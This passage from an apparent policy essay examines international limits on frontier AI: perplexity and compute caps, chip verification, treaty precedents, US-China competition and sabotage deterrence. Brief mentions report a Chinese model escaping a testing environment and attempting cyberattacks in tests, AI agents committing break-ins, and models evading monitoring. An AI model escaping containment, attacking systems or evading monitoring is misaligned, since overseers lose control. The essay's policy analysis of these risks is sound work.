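Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 105. If one company's software splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, the companies would report log-perplexities of 0.70 and 0.53. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring the error per character would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly said that adjusting for it isn't hard.

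Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project still think a perplexity limit would be good, because it would slow capabilities and companies could improve the standard later. But they prefer other forms of pacing, and suspect current models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers without crossing any perplexity limit. They also warn of an "overhang", in which developers keep discovering better methods they aren't allowed to use and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. Almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, so they would also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms.

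Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued for capping the compute that companies spend, or for requiring a delay before they deploy a new model. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the closest to the danger that worries both companies, but to track it, outsiders would have to rely heavily on what developers tell them.

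Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies that already admit outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. Between the United States and China, a limit based on perplexity would be a poor substitute for one based on compute, because inspectors would need access to a rival's unfinished model to measure its perplexity. Inspectors can count chips without access to the model, and a compute limit can include reinforcement learning, as the one drafted by Scher and colleagues does.

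### Checking on declared chips

Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips a country declares are doing only what it says, and look for chips it hasn't declared. Both tasks are easier for computing hardware than for data or algorithms, because developers need a lot of hardware and keep it in large buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

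Verification would begin with an inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could start immediately because this requires no new technology, but countries would have to let inspectors in, which the United States and China haven't agreed to do.

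Chips could also report their own location. A trusted computer sends a chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that only that chip could produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. This would save many inspection visits, but an owner could refuse to update the chips' software, and Scher and colleagues described such remote checks in 2025 as at an early stage. They would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access.

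Even if inspectors know where the chips are, a data centre's operator could claim to be answering users' questions while training a new model. Running the same question through the same model and software should reproduce the same answer. Inspectors could therefore record what goes in and out of a sealed group of chips, pick some answers at random and try to reproduce them on a computer they trust. If the results matched, the chips probably spent that time as declared. Inspectors could also limit how much data enters and leaves each group, because training a large model across several sealed groups would require moving far more data than answering questions does.

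Verification is difficult because an inspector who can examine everything can also steal secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a survey from the University of Oxford, covers secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for both sides to verify their hardware and code. In principle, American and Chinese engineers could examine the same checking device, seal it together and let it report only whether the rules had been followed. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the device, which is difficult when both have expert hackers. Plan A would partly avoid the secrecy problem by sharing the algorithms, though the models would still be worth stealing.

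### Looking for undeclared chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies can make them, and governments already rely on this to enforce export controls. Chips already sold are harder to find. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence work. They think voluntary declarations would never be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

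Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, with the declared ones in audited "whitesites". If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be equivalent to 150,000, which together could do 10^26 operations in about 16 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It also matters a great deal whether the missing chips are scattered among thousands of small owners or sitting in one secret building, which the percentage doesn't show.

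People are another source of information, because a secret project would need engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if several dozen stopped publishing and moved to the same town. This could work well in countries where researchers can change jobs and talk to journalists, but it would work less well where the state can punish a whistleblower's family, so violations would be easier to detect in some countries than in others.

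Verification should be cheap compared with the data centres it checks. If Plan A's initial hardware cost $5 billion, which is within Kokotajlo's estimate, that would be 1% of a $500 billion investment in data centres. Inspectors' salaries and any slowdown of the chips would be additional costs.

Time is a bigger constraint than money. Developing verification that requires no trust between the parties would take one to two years, according to the summary of Plan A, so a programme that started now would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. But governments can build the verification technology before they agree on any limit. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to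 prepare verification measures, which would cost little even if no treaty followed.

### Hidden sites, scattered training and smaller models

A country could cheat by building a secret data centre. A small one might well escape notice, but a project to overtake the declared frontier would need a steady supply of new chips, a lot of power and many skilled people for months or years. Each of these needs would give the other side a chance to detect the project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but expect this to change if governments come to see superintelligence as a source of military advantage. This is a good reason to start counting chips before anyone has a reason to hide them.

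A cheater could instead spread training over many small sites. The chips would have to exchange results, which is inefficient over slow connections. The draft treaty therefore limits the memory of unmonitored clusters and the speed of the links between them. Better methods for training over slow connections would make these limits less effective. Plan A assumes that compute nobody can track will become feasible after about ten years. If that period began with a deal in 2028, it would end in 2038, two years before superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

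The strongest objection to both designs is that AI might improve without large training runs, because a new approach might need far fewer chips than current methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty wouldn't withstand such a change. They reply that the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it soon, and that restricting research makes a breakthrough less likely. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, since a researcher could have a good idea at home, test it on a legal computer and tell nobody.

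How long a compute cap stays effective depends on how much researchers need large experiments to find better methods. The commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a strict cap would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it over time. If efficiency improved at a tenth of its current rate under the cap, a hundredfold gain would take about 42 years instead of a little over four. If the true share is closer to 10%, the cap would delay that gain by only a few months, and the treaty would depend almost entirely on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

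## What does the record of earlier treaties suggest?

Governments have never limited AI by treaty, but they have signed more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects, and researchers have measured the effects of a few. In the broadest review, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues concluded that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

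### What treaties achieve on average

The review took ten years. Hoffman's team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies could measure outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

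Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and studies link it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

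Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better. Effects were largest at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when a treaty came into force, so much of the benefit may come from the negotiations themselves.

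This finding is discouraging for most of the AI agreements that governments have reached so far, which are declarations and dialogues without penalties, but more encouraging for a deal between a few powerful countries that includes penalties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it in support of restricting trade with countries that fail certification, as Trager and colleagues propose. But trade treaties work partly because countries join them to gain access to markets. A country that joined an AI treaty only to keep that access would still have a reason to cheat on the AI rules.

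The review is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Its fifty-three treaties are about one in 5,000 of all treaties, and they are not a random sample. The team left out treaties between two countries, which excludes the main American–Soviet arms agreements and would exclude a deal between only the United States and China. A Z-statistic also depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so four times as much data roughly doubles it for the same effect. A treaty can also work even if no one can measure its effect, especially a security treaty, which is meant to prevent rare events. Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers may simply not have studied many treaties enough. Almost every country has joined the children's convention, yet *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* was, to its authors' knowledge, only the second quantitative analysis of what adopting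 it did. The first had found weak signs of higher measles vaccination.

The main academic dispute about such studies predates the review and concerns which countries sign. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that treaties mostly screen, meaning that the countries that join would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. Screening usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is, so correcting for it might make Hoffman's results more discouraging. It also weakens the finding on enforcement, because governments that intend to comply are more willing to accept penalties, and adding penalties to a treaty that its members intend to break might achieve much less.

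### Nuclear weapons

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy from the mine onwards, with inspectors to look for violations (*Baruch Plan*). No country would be able to veto punishments. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each after a further stage of international control, but the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious talks. The Soviet counter-proposal would have required countries to destroy their bombs within three months of ratification.

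A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union ended it with a veto in the Security Council in June 1948. According to State Department records, the American delegate told the Council that the Soviet Union objected to the loss of sovereignty and did not dispute that the plan would work. A Department of Energy history describes how the United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear weapons programs throughout this period. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

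The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted the bomb under control, but much of their disagreement was about who should give something up first. The same could happen with AI. The United States would probably want to count China's chips before slowing down, while China might want American companies to slow down before it let inspectors in. One advantage with AI is that both countries could stop large training runs on the same day and restart them if the deal collapsed.

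The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed partly because it required less of the great powers. Five countries kept their bombs and promised to work towards disarmament. The rest promised never to build any and accepted inspections by the IAEA, in return for help with nuclear power and some assurance about their neighbours. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) attributes their acceptance of intrusive inspections to a strong belief in the danger. President John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 1963 he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though nobody knows how much the treaty did to keep the number down.

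*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that the IAEA then investigated and found Iran in violation. The agency can only report a violation, so punishment was up to the UN Security Council. The Council's sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its programme. The United States left that deal in 2018 while inspectors were still finding that Iran complied, and Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. An AI treaty that relied on sanctions would need the country imposing them to keep its own commitments too.

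The START treaties are a closer precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for inspections between rivals at the frontier of AI. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors were stationed around the clock at certain of each other's facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, that no major power will restrain itself while its adversaries advance. But Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise halt inspections of data centres.

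### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and the following year set up Biopreparat, a secret programme that eventually employed more than 50,000 people. Biopreparat produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. The West learned how large the programme was only when two Biopreparat scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

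Alibek wrote that Soviet officials never believed the United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, though it had. If so, the Soviet Union cheated partly because it thought its rival was cheating. Inspections might have reassured Moscow about the American programme as well as exposing its own. The case also counts against *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that once leaders understand how dangerous a race to superintelligence is, the prospect of conflict may be enough enforcement. Fear of an adversary's weapons can just as easily lead a government to build its own in secret.

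Members gained little from the convention except each other's promises, and they have not been able to strengthen it much. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide significant work in undeclared facilities, and the government also worried about protecting companies' secrets. American officials could raise both objections to AI inspections. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* predicts that countries would still find it hard to agree on new obligations today. This history is a reason not to sign an AI treaty now and leave verification for later.

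The Chemical Weapons Convention includes verification. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the inspected country can't refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. But under the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

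Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also get help with peaceful chemistry and avoid restrictions on buying certain chemicals. By 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another government is politically risky and finding nothing is embarrassing. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. After investigators established this, the other members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The most likely serious violators of an AI treaty would be the United States and China, which both have vetoes too.

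Verified arms control is rare. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Any lessons for AI from this record, hopeful or gloomy, rest on a handful of cases.

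### The ozone layer

Supporters of treaties usually cite the success of the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987 to cut CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by about 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

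Countries had reason to join the Montreal Protocol because members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the phase-out. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements. Political scientists call a problem "benign" when countries' interests line up, and *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* notes that some apply the term to ozone in Europe. Frontier AI is far less benign. Developers could keep selling their existing models under a limit, but these are a poor replacement for superintelligence to a company or government that thinks it would bring them enormous wealth or power.

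Violations of the CFC ban could also be detected in the atmosphere, without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Training an AI model, by contrast, leaves no chemical trace, and the heat a data centre gives off and the electricity it uses don't reveal what its chips are computing.

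### How far AI resembles these cases

AI most resembles the successful cases in its supply chain. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, just as few could make CFCs and few countries could enrich uranium. But better training methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount fell to a third every year, as Scher and colleagues assume for training compute, inspectors would be looking for less than a kilogram after three years. An AI treaty would gradually approach what *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls its "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

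A finished AI model is more like a germ than a bomb, because a thief can copy it and leave the owner with the original. Destroying declared copies would therefore prove much less than destroying declared chemical weapons did. AI is also more profitable than any other technology in these cases. In Finke's comparison, AI poses a substantial risk of human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and controlling it requires economic sacrifice, as environmental treaties do. Nuclear bombs never brought in revenue, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not threaten shareholders with the loss of profits from selling them.

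Withdrawal from an AI treaty could also become dangerous much faster than withdrawal from a nuclear one. Finke suggests that a country should give four months' notice before leaving an AI treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in one comparison had shorter notice periods. But a signatory that already had the data centres would not need to build any. Other governments had more than three years to respond after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they still failed to stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

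### Can a treaty arrive in time?

Treaties of this kind have taken a long time, even counting only from a government's first formal proposal.

| Treaty | First proposed | Opened for signature | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1993 | 1997 | 25 |
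| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | 6 |

If we count from Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, an AI treaty would come into force in 2029 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, and in 2048 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both dates are optimistic, because the draft didn't come from a government, and neither the United States nor China has formally proposed a limit.

Some forecasters think there is only about a year left. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

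These forecasts have changed a lot. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's forecasts barely changed. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. A forecast that moves this far because of one report about one company could move back, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3.

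Others have changed their views in the same direction, though *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists many sceptics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If Patel is right, governments have around three years, which is less than any of the four treaties took. Those treaties took 6 to 25 years, but governments weren't negotiating seriously for much of that time. The Montreal Protocol came into force 25 months after its final talks began in December 1986.

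Governments have moved faster still after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by October a convention was in force that required countries to report such accidents. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the ban took effect that October. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within two months of a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013. So the claim that no treaty can arrive in time is too strong.

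However, all three agreements built on earlier work. The IAEA already had guidelines on reporting accidents, test-ban negotiations had been going on since 1958, and Syria joined a convention that already had inspectors. AI has a draft treaty, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* found that most ways of verifying an AI agreement are immature and would take substantial time to test. Scher and colleagues want measures ready when leaders decide to act, and the record supports that approach. Governments could also sign a general framework first and add detailed protocols later, as they did with ozone and tobacco, but the protocol on illicit tobacco trade took six years to enter into force after it was agreed.

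Counting on a shock to produce a treaty is also risky. The Cuban crisis frightened leaders without killing millions, but the first AI accident bad enough to do so might not leave anyone able to negotiate. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents were a milder shock. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, but it did nothing to limit AI development.

Fast agreements also tend to leave out whatever is hardest to check. In 1963 the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need, so they left those tests legal. Both countries later conducted more tests underground than they had in the atmosphere. A hurried AI treaty would probably cap large training runs but leave research on algorithms unrestricted, which would give developers a strong incentive to move their best people to that research.

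## Would restraint hand the lead to a rival country?

A treaty with gaps favours whichever country is readier to exploit them, and people in Washington usually assume that would be China. They argue that the country with the best AI will gain economic and military power over the rest, perhaps permanently, and that China wants that power and won't hold back just because the United States does. On this view, domestic rules would slow only American companies, and a treaty would slow only the countries that kept it. The more careful countries would end up weaker, and AI would be no safer, because a less careful government would build the dangerous systems instead.

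President Trump holds most of this view. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he thought winning would help with the risks. The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the only guardrail AI needs. Yet he announced the White House Accord 16 days later, so he doesn't think every precaution helps China.

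Other opponents of global rules have somewhat different reasons. At the New Delhi summit in February, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to reject global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) cites bureaucracy, centralised control and national sovereignty, not the danger that China would break a treaty. Kratsios was also there to promote American AI exports. Thierer does make the argument about rivals, and adds that trying to remove one existential risk can create others, including war. But he accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses, and he wants governments to keep talking.

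### How far ahead is the United States?

Some measures show almost no American lead. In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record.

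By December the gap looked much larger. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Qi Ruifeng (2026) points out that no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th with a score of 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in late October, adding harder tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, so the new test accounts for much of its fall.

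The US government's AI testing centre had already run into this problem. In April, CAISI (2026) tested V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about two months behind the best American models. On CAISI's own selection, it was about eight months behind. Four of the results show why:

| Test | Are the questions public? | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
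|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a test on which every model scores above 90% can't show much of a gap. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, though it belongs to one of the two competing governments. The research group Epoch AI independently reached a similar figure, estimating that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months. Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for released models, but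 nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for unreleased ones.

### What a seven-month lead can buy

Suppose Chinese developers keep up their usual pace. If American developers stopped completely, they would lose a seven-month lead in seven months. If they went at half speed, they would lose it in 14 months, but they would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would still gain only seven extra months for safety work. A country that slows down alone can gain at most as much extra time as its lead before it falls behind.

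That is less than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The objection is therefore largely right about a long unilateral slowdown, but much weaker against ordinary safety rules. If a law made developers test each finished model for 30 days while they worked on the next one, every release would come a month later, but the delays wouldn't accumulate.

Existing rules haven't visibly slowed AI developers. The speed-up in pretraining that Cotra and Denain measured began in early 2026, as California's safety law took effect, and Chinese companies have stayed within 14 months of the frontier despite China's security assessments. Developers in both countries might have moved faster without these rules, though, and no government has yet tried a rule meant to slow them down.

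Losing the lead also matters less if a small lead brings little power. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether a slight lead would let a country dominate others. A country might need AI many generations better than its rivals', which would be hard to achieve while rivals can steal its models or copy what they learn from them. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney raise a similar doubt, since the two countries are only months apart.

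In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety reply that a country with a lead of a few months might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, if it were the first to have AI systems do all its AI research. If they are right, the lead is most valuable at the stage when Amodei wants speed limits. But people would also be most likely to lose control of AI at that stage, so the country in front might not be the one that benefits.

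### Copying the leader

The calculation above assumed that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, but distillation makes it somewhat dependent. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than finding out how to produce such answers from scratch.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling US models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters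 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. Qi gives a lot of credit to Chinese engineers, who found more efficient ways to train and run models because they had fewer chips.

If the American official is right about distillation, racing is a poor way to stay ahead, because Chinese developers can use each better American model to improve their own. Slowing down would then shrink the lead less, since they would have less to copy. If distillation is only a small factor, Chinese developers would keep advancing at nearly the same pace even if the United States slowed down. American companies are now trying to block distillation, which might show how much it matters. But the United States has tightened chip exports at the same time, so if the lead grows, it will be hard to tell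 which measure was responsible.

Open-weight models spread abilities even faster. Since January 2026, the best ones have lagged the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. NIST warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the frontier at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, as the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Commerce Department.

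This limits what American rules can do about misuse. A law that keeps a dangerous ability out of ChatGPT might gain only a few months before something similar is free to download. Winning the race doesn't solve this either, since a better American model might help defenders but wouldn't remove a Chinese one from anyone's computer. Only the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing such models. It would have many companies to deal with, because China has dozens of capable developers, while the United States has three at the frontier (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

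### Would China hold back?

Chinese leaders say they take the risks seriously. At the Washington summit in September, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", ABC News reports. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio and others in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei now wants a similar limit on automated research.

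Statements like these are easy to make. China's actions would be better evidence, but they are mixed. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no sign, in rhetoric or investment, that China was racing to build human-level AI. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). On the other hand, China's rules don't restrict what companies build internally, and its government has never formally offered to limit frontier AI. Chinese companies may also be learning about the risks first-hand. Khanna writes that Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August.

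An official in Beijing could make the same objection about the United States, with at least as much evidence. The American president has said he wants to stay ahead because the winner of the AI race wins, and his science adviser has told other governments to reject global rules. If each government cites the other's refusal as its reason to race, the race doesn't show that either would refuse a deal it could verify.

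### Do export controls help or hurt a deal?

Amodei wants American AI developers to slow down without losing their lead over China. He opposes a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes pacing development at home and holding talks with China while keeping export controls in place. These policies are compatible because a larger lead gives American developers more time to be cautious. If controls extended a seven-month lead to 12 months, the United States could gain five more months before China caught up.

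It is unclear how much the controls have contributed to the American lead so far. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones despite the controls, but might have come closer with more chips. American companies also have more money, with $285.9 billion in private AI investment according to the AI Index. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, reports that the controls had the side effect of pushing Chinese companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology, the kind that spreads furthest.

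Export controls could help bring about a deal because China wants advanced chips. The United States could offer to sell more of them if China let inspectors see how it used the chips. Controls also leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to find. But they give the United States bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them. Amodei's plan to keep the controls in place would preserve the American lead but leave American negotiators with less to offer.

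The case against controls is that they make Beijing more likely to see a proposed limit on compute as an attempt to contain China. Controls haven't prevented small agreements, such as the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, but a treaty that limited Chinese companies would require far more trust.

The longer-term harm from export controls may be greater. Tracking chips is easy only while a handful of companies make all the advanced ones. The longer China goes without foreign chips, the more reason it has to build its own supply chain, and other countries would know much less about that one. Export controls would probably do more to help reach a deal if the United States announced in advance what China could do to have them relaxed, but as far as is publicly known, it hasn't.

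### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain rivals without trusting them. No great power, they argue, would wait quietly while another built a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. It would threaten to sabotage the project first. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work like this:

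1. Each country spies on the others' AI projects and makes clear what it won't tolerate, above all fully automated AI research.
2. If a rival goes ahead, the country starts with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centres.
3. Because each country expects this, none makes a bid for dominance.

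In a nuclear standoff, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country would strike before its rival finished building a superintelligence, so it would need to know how close the rival was, which is difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms aren't, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country could mistake a new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it, or overlook a breakthrough until it was too late to stop it.

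Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. In his view, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is easy to disrupt in other ways, since security at most laboratories is lax and only a few suppliers make the necessary equipment. They also think threats can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them.

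A more basic problem is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country whose only alternative is to give up its project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose both outcomes are worth 0 to the country, and success is worth 10. With even a 5% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.5 on average, which is better than halting. To change that choice, the saboteur has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which makes war more likely.

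Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat of attack would make the rival spend money on defence and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. They add that states would be tempted to attack dangerous AI projects with or without MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits beforehand. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM created the danger, but it makes their case for MAIM depend on agreements that make attacks less likely.

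Deterrence is therefore less of an alternative to coordination than it seems. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was building. Hendrycks and Khoja want verification and talks about red lines, and hope that deterrence would lead to enforceable agreements. Like a compute limit, deterrence would weaken as algorithms improved, as *Against racing to AGI* points out.

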